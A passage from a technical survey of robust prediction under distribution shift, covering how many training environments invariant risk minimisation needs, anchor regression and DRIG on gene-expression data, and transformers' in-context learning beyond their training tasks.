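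B(μₑ − μₑ′) = 0.

So the representation cannot depend on any direction in which the training means differ. If the differences span all d dimensions, it cannot depend on the environmental features at all, so B = 0. Since m environments have at most m − 1 independent differences, spanning all d dimensions takes at least d + 1 environments.

When the variances are unequal, Rosenfeld and colleagues need two further conditions, both of which involve writing one environment's mean as a combination of the others, μ = Σαᵢμᵢ. First, the weights αᵢ must not add up to 1, which excludes cases such as three means on one line. Second, the ratio (σ² − Σαᵢσᵢ²)/(1 − Σαᵢ) must differ between at least two environments. When the variances are equal, this ratio is always σ², so the second condition fails, but the subtraction above doesn't need that condition to give the result.

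The proof also excludes classifiers with β = 0, which ignore their features. Such a classifier meets the condition trivially, and so does one that guesses at random, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* points out. IRM avoids these solutions only because it also minimises the training risk.

Under an earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues, nine environments are sufficient for IRM with three invariant and six environmental features. The newer theorem lowers this to seven and shows that six are too few. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with these numbers of features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed badly when the environmental means changed sign, although with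 six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Training was unstable, though, and often fell back to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were tuned carefully.

In a second simulation with unit variances, the mean of the matched projection, which measures how strongly it predicts the label, was close to √(d − m) for d environmental features and m training environments. An invariant predictor's strength is about √k if it has k features whose means come from a standard normal distribution. If this pattern holds, with 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, a predictor that uses only environmental features would beat the invariant one in training until there were about 90 environments. The exact figure depends on how the simulation scatters the means, but five hospitals are unlikely to be enough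 for the invariant predictor to win if dozens of image properties differ between them.

### Adding a third environment

The two-feature example needs at least three environments, but some choices of the third don't help. Each row below adds a different third environment to the original two.

| Third mean | Mean of the projection there | Accuracy of the projection there (%) | Does IRM's condition rule it out? |
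|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | 98.3 | No |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| (2, 1.1) | 2.19 | 98.6 | Yes, with enough data |

The mean (3, 0) lies on the line through (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the projection has the same distribution in this environment as in the other two. The three environments now outnumber the two environmental features, but the differences between their means still span only one direction.

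At (1, −1) the projection carries no information about the label. The differences between the means now span both dimensions, and no combination of environmental features meets IRM's condition. A method that compares the environments is still necessary, because ERM would continue to use the first environmental feature, whose mean is 2, 1 and 1 in the three environments.

The mean (2, 1.1) is also off the line, so with infinite data it is as good as (1, −1). But it moves the projection's mean by only 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between two environments, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes

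2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0707² ≈ 3,100

examples from each. For the environment at (1, −1), where the difference is 2.12, four examples from each would do.

Even with unlimited data, a penalty may be too weak to act on such a small difference. The projection's error rates in the three environments are 1.69%, 1.69% and 1.42%. V-REx would select the projection over the invariant feature until the penalty weight reached about 250,000, compared with 80 on the coloured digits.

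Rosenfeld and colleagues note that if the environments' parameters come from a continuous distribution, exact degeneracy, as with (3, 0), has probability zero, but (2, 1.1) is almost as unhelpful in practice. The same issue affects *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), which infers which features have a stable relation to the outcome. Its convergence rates depend on both the amount of data and how much the environments differ. The method assumes that the underlying relation is invariant, and its experiments used only linear models with normally distributed noise.

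### Non-linear representations

A non-linear representation can behave differently in different parts of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to build a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data and relies on them elsewhere.

If all the environmental variances are 1, an example's environmental features typically lie about √d from their mean. The construction places a ball of radius √(εd), with ε slightly above 1, around each training mean μₑ, and another around −μₑ, where the examples with label −1 lie. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it also outputs the environmental features, and the classifier on top uses the coefficients ERM would choose.

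The share of training data outside the balls is at most

exp(−d × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this share is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRMv1 penalty is of the order of the share squared, multiplied by the sum of d and the average squared length of the training means. The V-REx variance penalty, when computed on error rates, is at most a quarter of the share squared. Held-out data from the training environments would not reveal the problem either, because almost none of the examples would fall outside the balls.

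Now suppose a test environment's mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d away from every μₑ and every −μₑ. The predictor then gives the same answers as ERM on all but a fraction q of the test data, where

q = (2m/(√π·δ)) × exp(−δ²).

With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005. The required distance is then 134, which is much more than the construction needs. If the test mean is 30 away from a training mean, a typical test example is √(30² + 1,000) ≈ 44 away from that training mean, which is outside the ball's radius of 39. A distance of 30 corresponds to a shift of about one standard deviation in each of the 1,000 features.

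Agreement with ERM is harmful only if ERM itself fails in the new environment. To guarantee that, the theorem adds three assumptions. ERM's coefficients on v must work reasonably well in every training environment, which means that for some γ below 1 their score at μₑ is at least 1 − γ times that of the environment's own best coefficients. The test mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, −Σαₑμₑ. And the reversed signal must be strong enough to outweigh the invariant features:

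Σαₑ‖μₑ‖² ≥ (‖a‖²/τ² + |β₀|/2 + s)/(1 − γ),

where β₀ is the log-odds of the label before seeing any features, and s is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's output. The error rate in the new environment is then above 0.975 − q, or more than 97.4% with the numbers above.

The theorem needs many environmental features. With only two, and ε = 1.5, the bound allows up to 94% of the training data to lie outside the balls. The theorem also doesn't cover an exact reversal of one training mean, because −μₑ has its own ball and the predictor behaves correctly there, so the test mean has to be somewhere new as well as reversed. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

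The proof's largest gap is that it shows only that such a predictor exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training may prefer it because using the environmental features outside the balls slightly lowers the training risk. But that gain is as tiny as the share of data outside the balls, and whether training finds such a predictor is an empirical question.

### Invariance that stops at the training environments

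Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, looked for this failure in trained networks. They made a variant of Colored MNIST with five environments, where every digit has its own randomly chosen "colour" (a vector of 50 numbers) in each environment. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify an image's environment from a network's representation of the image.

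Every algorithm tested, including ERM, reached a representation in which the training environments were indistinguishable. Images from an unseen environment were still easy to tell apart from the training images, and the error on them was usually above 80%. The networks had probably learned the training colours of each digit and mapped them to the same features, which does not determine how they map new colours.

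Galstyan and colleagues also split the error into parts, according to what a better classifier could have achieved with the same representation. On the coloured digits, a classifier trained on the unseen environment's own representations would have separated the digits almost perfectly. The representation still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but arranged it differently from how the original classifier had learned to read it.

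The one exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the environment. When the penalty weight was close to 1, its error on the unseen environment was 9%, the same as in training, and the unseen environment was also indistinguishable from the training ones. At a weight of 0.1 the error stayed above 70%, and at higher weights the representation collapsed and the training error rose. So invariance in training can carry over to new environments, but here it did so only for a narrow range of penalty weights.

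By contrast, training on Camelyon17, the collection of tumour slides from five hospitals, made the hospitals less distinguishable, including the unseen ones, but this didn't improve accuracy. Across models, Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between how indistinguishable the hospitals were and the error on a new one. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from representations in which tumour and healthy tissue from the new hospital were no longer separable.

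They then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its representation and trained only a classifier on top. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart, yet the error on the test hospital was 7% to 8%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network also had a different architecture and a great deal of extra training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, but it does show that a representation can generalise well without making hospitals look alike.

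Kamath and colleagues also study mathematically when a relation that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. Their family of environments that changes direction partway shows that it is not enough for the probabilities to vary continuously. They get a positive result if the probabilities vary analytically, meaning that their values on any small stretch determine them everywhere. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two distinct environments are enough for ideal IRM to find all the invariant predictors.

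This result is compatible with the requirement of d + 1 environments because the two results concern different sets of representations. A representation can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways, and two randomly chosen environments will almost never make a bad grouping look invariant. Continuous features allow infinitely many projections, so a projection can be tailored to whichever two environments the developer has. When Kamath and colleagues extend their result to infinitely many inputs, they need a whole region of training environments instead of two.

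A method that finds all the invariant predictors must still choose between them. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a perfectly stable relation to the label, but a predictor can't use both and stay invariant. The first feature gives a squared-error loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. Its loss grows with θ because the feature is more often zero, and so uninformative, when θ is large. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, even though its loss rises to almost 0.50 in the worst environment, which is no better than always predicting zero.

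### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM and similar objectives require d + 1 environments. Other methods can work with fewer if the environments differ in additional ways that the methods can use.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) starts with a method that makes the logic of the linear proof explicit. The method computes the average input for label +1 in each environment, removes the directions in which these averages differ, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It needs the same d + 1 environments as IRM but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. With the means (2, 1) and (1, 2), it would remove only the direction (1, −1) and keep the misleading projection. Adding a third mean, (1, −1), would make it remove both environmental features.

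Their second method compares covariances. It needs only two environments because, in the model, all environmental features in an environment share the same noise variance. If that variance is 1 in one environment and 1.5 in another, the covariance changes in all d environmental directions and in none of the invariant ones. The method can't help in the worked example, where the variances are equal, and Wang and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when the variances are close. For instance, detecting a difference between variances of 1 and 1.05 in a single feature would take about 13,000 examples per environment, by the same standard as before.

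More classes can also make up for fewer environments. With k classes, each environment provides k averages instead of one, so ⌈d/k⌉ + 1 environments are enough. For 100 environmental features and 10 classes, this is 11 environments instead of 101. The proof assumes that the averages for different classes shift in different directions. If a change of scanner moves the features of all ten classes in the same way, the extra classes don't reduce the number of environments needed.

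These guarantees hold for linear data. For neural networks, Wang and colleagues apply the method to the features of an already trained network and report consistent gains in worst-case accuracy on several real datasets.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed to the order of log d. Two of its authors, Rosenfeld and Risteski, also wrote the original critique. The paper drops the assumption that all environmental features share one variance and instead gives each environment its own covariance matrix, which can be arbitrary except that it includes a random component.

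The method divides the environments into small batches. It keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the first batch, then repeats the search within that set using the next batch. A combination of environmental features may match in one batch by chance but is unlikely to match again in a new one. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining dimensions, which is where the logarithm comes from. Chen and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can still fail on the same data with d or fewer environments, because they don't use the differences in covariance. The guarantee for the new method assumes unlimited data from each environment and a known number of invariant features.

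### Recent bounds on the number of environments

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) take a different approach in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They treat training and test environments as random draws from the same population and assume that at least one available predictor has acceptably low error in all of them. They assume nothing else about how the environments are related.

Their answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every subset, some predictor does well on that subset and badly on all the others. The number of training environments needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension can be very small if the environments are similar. At worst, it is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility.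 For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is about the number of features, so the worst case grows at much the same rate as d + 1.

The guarantee allows failure on a small share of environments. If environments with means like (−2, −1) make up less than that share of the population, a predictor can fail on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. If they never occur in the population, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. This assumption is reasonable for a random sample of hospitals in one country, but less so if the manufacturer later replaces every scanner.

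Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples each environment should contribute. The required number falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, but only down to a fixed minimum. A huge number of environments with a handful of examples each is therefore not enough for the paper's bound on test error. The bound also includes the average distance between the training and test distributions. More data or more environments do not by themselves reduce this distance, and nobody can measure it before seeing the test environment. If the distributions barely overlap, the distance exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information.

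Zheng also reports a result from earlier work with Teng that a few training environments can be enough if the shifts between them are large. In the worked example, the shifts must also go in the right directions. A third environment with mean (30, −27) would be far from the first two, but its mean lies on the same line as theirs, and the projection would still be 98.3% accurate there. The much smaller move of the third mean from (2, 1.1) to (2, 2) reduces the number of examples needed to expose the projection from about 3,100 per environment to about 32.

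## Gene-expression data: larger shifts along seen directions and any shift along unseen ones

The results on counting environments show when a method can find the invariant predictor exactly. When there are too few environments, they show little more than that the method can fail. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study how low the error can be when training covers only some of the directions that shift at test time. They derive an answer for a linear model, then test several methods on measurements of gene activity. Gene data suit this question because biologists can suppress one gene at a time, so they know along which axis each environment shifts.

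### A linear model with a hidden cause

Suppose we want to predict the activity of one gene, y, from the activities x of several others. In each environment,

x = a + η

y = β*·x + ξ.

Here η is the usual variation of the inputs from cell to cell, ξ is the noise in the outcome, and a is a shift that the environment adds to the inputs. The distribution of a differs between environments, while the true coefficients β* and the joint distribution of η and ξ stay the same. One training environment, the reference, has no shift.

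The two noise terms may be correlated because of a hidden cause, such as an unmeasured gene that regulates both an input gene and the target. When the hidden gene is active, x and y rise together, so x predicts y better than it would through its own effect alone. Least squares uses this extra correlation, which improves its predictions as long as x varies for its usual reasons. But if an experimenter suppresses x directly, the hidden gene doesn't change, and relying on the extra correlation makes the predictions worse. P(y | x) therefore changes between environments even though β* does not.

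A matrix M describes the shifts expected at test time by limiting the mean square of the shift a in every direction. It can allow large shifts along one direction and none along another. The robust risk of a predictor is its largest mean squared error over all shifts within this limit.

### An axis that shifted in training

Take a single input with true coefficient 1, input-noise variance 1, outcome-noise variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 between the two noises. If the shift has mean square m, the prediction bx has error

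(1 − b)²(1 + m) + (1 − b) + 1.

Without a shift, the best coefficient is 1.5, which least squares finds in the reference environment. With a shift, the best coefficient is 1 + 0.5/(1 + m). For m = 9, such as a fixed shift of 3, this robust coefficient is 1.05. Using it instead of the least-squares coefficient raises the error from 0.75 to 0.95 without the shift, but lowers it from 3.0 to 0.975 with the shift.

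Anchor regression can find the robust coefficient from training data whose shifts are smaller than 3. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, split each residual (the outcome minus the prediction) into the average residual of its environment and a remainder. The method minimises

mean square of the remainders + γ × mean square of the environment averages.

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. Suppose two equally large training environments shift x by −1 and +1. Their average residuals are −(1 − b) and 1 − b, so the penalty is γ(1 − b)². A shift with mean square γ would add the same amount to the error. With γ = 9, anchor regression therefore returns b = 1.05, although x never shifted by more than 1 in training.

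| Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (γ = 0) | 0.750 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 25.750 |
| 1.25 (γ = 1, pooled least squares) | 0.813 | 0.875 | 1.375 | 7.063 |
| 1.05 (γ = 9) | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 1.203 |
| 1 (true coefficient, γ → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of γ doesn't have to be precise. The coefficient for γ = 9 beats 1.5 once the mean square of the shift exceeds about 0.8, and it beats the true coefficient until the mean square reaches 19.

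The true coefficient has the same error however much x shifts, but another coefficient can have a lower error when the shifts are moderate. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives another example, in which three of four inputs shift by t. A model that uses all four has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. This is lower than the error of either invariant model in the comparison when t is below about 1.22, but it grows without limit as t increases.

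Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, the anchor objective equals the worst error over a set of shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which the environment means differed in training, and their squared size is at most γ times that of the training shifts, so the size of the largest shift covered grows with √γ. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies this idea to patient data from new hospitals, assuming that they differ from the training hospitals in the same ways the training hospitals differ from each other, but to a greater degree.

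### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. If x has the same mean in every environment but varies more in some than in others, the average residual is zero in each one, and γ has no effect.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this limitation with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

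R_min + γ × Σ wₑ(Rₑ − R_min),

where Rₑ is the mean squared error in environment e, R_min is the smallest of these errors, and the weights wₑ add up to 1. Suppose half the training data come from the reference environment and half from an environment that adds random shifts to x with mean 0 and variance 2. Anchor regression returns 1.25 for every γ. For DRIG, the difference between the two errors is 2(1 − b)², so the penalty is again γ(1 − b)² and γ = 9 gives 1.05. The whole objective is then 4.5 times the error in the shifted environment minus 3.5 times the error in the reference environment, the same kind of extrapolation with a negative weight that REx uses.

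Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG protects against shifts in both means and variances, up to γ times their size in training. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG gives the same answer as anchor regression. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two dimensions, while DRIG can protect against them in every dimension if every variable's noise changed. The proof assumes a reference environment in which the noise is no larger in any direction than in the other environments, although a weaker condition also suffices.

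The test of DRIG used human retinal cells from a large published experiment, and the task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes perturbed. In each test environment, the perturbed gene was outside the ten. DRIG's worst error fell as γ rose and levelled off at a γ of about 5. Anchor regression improved similarly but generally did worse than DRIG, and group DRO did worse than both. The 50 test environments were those on which least squares trained on unperturbed cells did worst, so they exaggerate the advantage over least squares. Because the training data included a perturbation of every gene in the model, every measured axis had some coverage.

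In a second test, Shen and colleagues predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG did better than pooled least squares, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. The evidence is weak because the test set was so small, but it fits the idea that regions can differ in more than their averages.

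### An axis that never shifted

Now suppose the training data come only from the reference environment. With unlimited data, we learn that x has variance 1, y has variance 3, and their covariance is 1.5, but these three numbers do not determine the true coefficient. Every row below fits them exactly, and if the noise is normally distributed, all the rows imply the same training distribution. The last two columns give the error after a shift with mean square 9.

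| True coefficient | Noise covariance | Outcome-noise variance | Error of 1.5 | Error of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 13 | 111 | 39 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 23.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 39 |

In the regression behind the variance-ratio formula, the problem was that an input barely varied. Here x varies enough for least squares to estimate its slope of 1.5 precisely, but the data lack variation in x that is independent of the hidden cause. Anchor regression and DRIG cannot supply that variation. With no difference between environments to penalise, both return 1.5 for every γ.

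Data partially identify a quantity when they narrow it down to a set of possible values but not to a single one. Kostin and colleagues show that, in the general model, the training data determine only the part of β* that lies along the directions spanned by the training shifts. If all test shifts stay within those directions, the data still fully determine the robust risk, because the unknown part of β* doesn't affect how the error changes. This is why anchor regression can offer a guarantee with only two environments. Unlike IRM, it doesn't have to rule out every misleading feature, because its guarantee covers only shifts along directions seen in training.

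If the test shifts include an unseen direction, the robust risk is only partially identified too. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk as the largest error over all permitted shifts and all values of the model's parameters that fit the training data. This risk would be infinite if β* could be arbitrarily large, so the developer has to set a limit C on its length.

With C = 2 in the one-dimensional example, a coefficient b has a worst-case robust risk of

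0.75 + (b − 1.5)² + γ′(2 + |b|)²,

where γ′ is the mean square of the unseen shift. The first two terms are the error in training. The last is the damage if the true coefficient is as far from b as the limit allows. As γ′ grows, the best choice of b falls from 1.5, and it reaches 0 at γ′ = 0.75. From then on the predictor ignores x, and its worst-case error is 3 + 4γ′. At γ′ = 9 this is 39, compared with 111 for least squares. Along a seen axis with the same noise, the best achievable error never exceeds 1, however large the shift.

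### The best achievable error

The theorem extends this calculation to many inputs. Let the test shifts have squared size up to γ times a matrix M_seen along seen directions, and up to γ′ along a set of unseen directions. The worst-case robust risk of a predictor with coefficients b is

R₀(b) + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_seen(β_S − b) + γ′(C_u + ‖b_u‖)².

R₀ is the error in the reference environment, β_S is the part of β* that the data determine, and b_u is the part of b along the unseen test directions. C_u = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) is the maximum possible length of the part of β* that the data do not determine.

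Once γ′ passes a threshold, the lowest achievable value is

γ′C_u² + the lowest robust risk for the seen shifts among predictors with b_u = 0.

The best predictor then puts no weight on the unseen test directions, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining. The term γ′C_u² remains for every algorithm, because the training data do not determine the true value of β*. Since γ′ is a squared size, doubling the distance of an unseen shift quadruples this term. Increasing γ has much less effect, because the error from seen shifts levels off.

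Anchor regression is close to optimal if the unseen shifts are very small. Its error and the best achievable error then both grow by (C_u + ‖b_u‖)² per unit of γ′, which is (2 + 1.5)² = 12.25 in the one-dimensional example. Anchor regression's error keeps growing at that rate, whereas the growth of the best achievable error slows to 4 per unit once abstaining is optimal. If all the test shifts are in new directions, the errors of anchor regression and least squares grow at the same rate, so protection against the seen shifts brings no benefit.

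Simulations with 15 inputs and six shifted training environments are consistent with this. Kostin and colleagues chose the true coefficients to be as unfavourable as the training data allowed. When the test shifts stayed in seen directions, the errors of the robust methods levelled off, while the error of least squares kept rising. When they added shifts along two unseen directions, every method's error rose linearly, but much faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the worst-case robust predictor.

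Ignoring x is the right choice for someone who has to guard against the worst case, but it can give a larger error than least squares. If the true coefficient is 1, as in the original example, ignoring x gives an error of 12 after the shift and least squares gives 3. At γ′ = 9, ignoring x is better only if the true coefficient is below two thirds. A biologist with good reason to expect a positive effect of about 1 should prefer least squares, even though its worst-case robust risk is almost three times as high.

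A small shift in training can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two environments shift x by −0.1 and +0.1. Dividing the difference in average y by the difference in average x estimates the true coefficient without bias from the hidden cause. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 5,000 examples per environment, compared with about 50 if the shifts are −1 and +1. As with ideal IRM on the coloured digits, any shift is enough in principle, but smaller shifts require more data.

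Unlabelled data from the new environment help less. A developer can use them to estimate the direction and size of the shift, and so to set M, but not to learn how y responds to the shift. Shen and colleagues use such data to choose γ and the weights of the environments, and they report lower errors on the retinal cells when they also have a few labelled test cells.

### Suppressing genes one at a time

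For their real-data experiment, Kostin and colleagues used leukaemia cells from the same published work as the retinal cells. After preprocessing, the dataset has 162,751 cells and 622 genes. In each perturbed environment, the experimenters had used CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of a single chosen gene.

Kostin and colleagues kept the 28 genes that were always active in unperturbed cells. They used each gene in turn as the target, with the three other genes that best predicted it as inputs. Each target had three training sets, one for each input gene, which made 84 in total. Each training set combined 10,691 unperturbed cells with 20 cells in which that input gene was suppressed.

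The test set mixed held-out cells that had the same input gene suppressed as in training with cells from unseen environments, where one of the other two input genes was suppressed. Cells from unseen environments made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. To vary the strength of the shift, Kostin and colleagues ranked the cells in each environment by how close the suppressed gene's activity was to its normal average. They tested on the closest 10% at strength 0.1 and the closest 90% at strength 0.9.

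They compared five methods:

- least squares, which ignores the environments
- anchor regression with γ = 50
- DRIG with γ = 50
- invariant causal prediction, which uses statistical tests to look for inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment
- the worst-case robust predictor, with a strength of 50, C_u = 1 and protection in all directions

The paper plots the mean squared errors, averaged over targets and training sets, without listing them.

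| Share of test cells from unseen environments | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG have the lowest errors |
| 33% | Anchor regression and DRIG do worse than least squares; the worst-case robust predictor does best |
| 67% | Same order, with a larger gap to the worst-case robust predictor |
| 100% | Same order, with the largest gap |

When the mixture included unseen environments, the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods also rose considerably as the shifts became stronger, while the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed fairly stable.

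Protection along one axis can make a method worse than least squares along another. Suppose two input genes each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and least squares gives each a coefficient of 1. Neither gene affects the target, but a hidden gene drives all three. If training includes suppression of the first input gene, anchor regression with a large γ sets that gene's coefficient to about 0. It then raises the other coefficient to 1.8, because the second gene provides much of the same information about the target. A test shift in the second gene with mean square m then adds 3.24m to the error, compared with m for least squares. The inputs in the real experiment were all good predictors of the same target, so a similar effect could easily have occurred there.

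The experiment tests coverage better than it tests magnitude. The 20 suppressed training cells came from the full range of the perturbed environment, but the test sets left out that environment's most strongly shifted cells. So even the 0% condition doesn't test the promised protection against shifts larger than those in training.

The value γ = 50 is also less extreme than it looks. The paper's general recipe weights each environment by its share of the training cells. The 20 suppressed cells are only 0.19% of the total, so γ = 50 protects against a mean shift about 30% as large as the one in training (about 9% in squared size). A different γ might have changed the gaps between the methods.

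The worst-case robust predictor had an advantage on the test sets with unseen environments because it allows for shifts in every direction, and those test sets contained such shifts. Allowing for them also made it do worse than anchor regression and DRIG in the 0% condition. Kostin and colleagues first published the theorem and the experiment in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### What the linear model leaves out

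A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so a small training shift can be enough to estimate the effect of a much larger one, which is why the error along seen directions levels off. If the true relation is curved, like the earlier y = x + 0.1x², the line becomes inaccurate far from the training data, and no choice of γ corrects this. The model also has no term for interactions between genes, so it can miss effects that appear only when two genes are suppressed together.

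In their model, Kostin and colleagues also assume that environments shift only the inputs. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the hidden cause shifts, and predicting with the true coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Anchor regression can protect against such shifts if the training environments contained them. DRIG also allows for shifts in the hidden cause, and for direct shifts in the outcome.

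Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to data whose shifts are linear in some hidden representation, such as the features of a neural network. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) uses this approach to extend DRIG-type guarantees to nonlinear models. Such guarantees depend on finding the right representation, which raises the same difficulties that IRM faces.

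Work from late 2026 has not removed these limits. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) still assumes a linear model with additive shifts. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves a robustness guarantee for a penalty of finite strength, but needs a further assumption to identify the true relation. Without that assumption, a function that uses inputs affected by the hidden cause can pass the method's invariance test with a lower error than the true function, so the method would select it.

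## Transformers trained on part of a space of linear tasks

In the linear theory of IRM, the training environments only have to differ in enough directions, and the size of the differences affects only how much data the method needs. Differing in enough directions is not always enough for trained neural networks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on tasks from one part of a ten-dimensional space and tested them on the rest.

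A transformer can often perform a new task from a few worked examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, the input might contain several English words with their French translations, followed by an English word to translate.

Linear regression gives a cleaner test of whether a network trained on some tasks learns a method that works on all of them. Each task is a vector w, and the input contains pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, sometimes with noise added. The model then receives a new x and has to predict its y. During training it sees many such inputs with different tasks, so it has to learn a method for inferring w from examples. Least squares is a good general method, and in ten dimensions it recovers any w exactly from ten noiseless examples.

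### The number of training tasks

In earlier work, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied how many tasks a model sees. Their paper, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of eight-dimensional tasks, drawn at random from all directions, and compared the models with two ideal predictors. The first averages the tasks on the list, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, which is the best approach if no other tasks exist. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, which is the best approach for tasks from the whole space.

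Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the list-based predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they began to outperform it on new ones. There was a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more data made the models' predictions more like those of the list-based predictor, and above it, more like those of ridge regression. The threshold was higher for larger models and for tasks with more dimensions.

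Models may generalise from a long list of tasks because training includes too little data on each task for them to memorise it. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models moved from retrieving known tasks to learning new ones. This shift disappeared, over the range they could test, when they kept the amount of data per rare task fixed. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) offers a theory that fits this result. In its model of documents on a limited set of topics, the general solution is available early, and the specialised one emerges only once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the data.

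### Training on a cap of the sphere

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a limited number of tasks that pointed in all directions. Goddard and colleagues limited the directions instead. Their task vectors all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around a chosen pole and measured coverage by the cap's half-angle, which is the angle from the pole to the edge. A half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it. They drew the test tasks from bands 5° wide at various distances from the pole, up to the region directly opposite.

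They trained 12 models, with half-angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each input contained 50 examples, and the models saw a newly drawn task every time, so they could not memorise a list of tasks.

When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the models solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low and roughly equal in every band, including the one opposite the pole. Label noise with variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°. Models with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold, and it stayed around 120° when the tasks had only three dimensions.

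Goddard and colleagues found thresholds for other kinds of task too. The threshold was about 135° for a classification problem. For functions computed by a small neural network, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the network's parameters. When they restricted the inputs x, rather than the tasks, to a cap, the transition was noisier and occurred at about 105°. A transition of some kind appeared in every setting they tried, but 120° is not a general constant.

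Models trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks inside the cap when the input contained only a few examples, because they had learned roughly where those tasks lie. The models above the threshold performed much like least squares, although their error never quite reached zero.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and the half-angle together, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Models trained on few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside the cap but failed opposite it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded in both places. A developer who only counts tasks could therefore mistake a large collection of similar tasks for good coverage.

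### Why the ideal solution for the cap fails outside it

The predictor with the lowest possible error on the training distribution would not generalise like this. It is the Bayesian one, which estimates the task as

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw,

where p(w) is the density of training tasks and L(w) is the likelihood of the examples if the task is w. Outside the cap p(w) is zero, so tasks there get no weight, however well they fit. With many examples and little noise, nearly all the weight goes to the best-fitting task in the cap, which is roughly the one closest to the true task.

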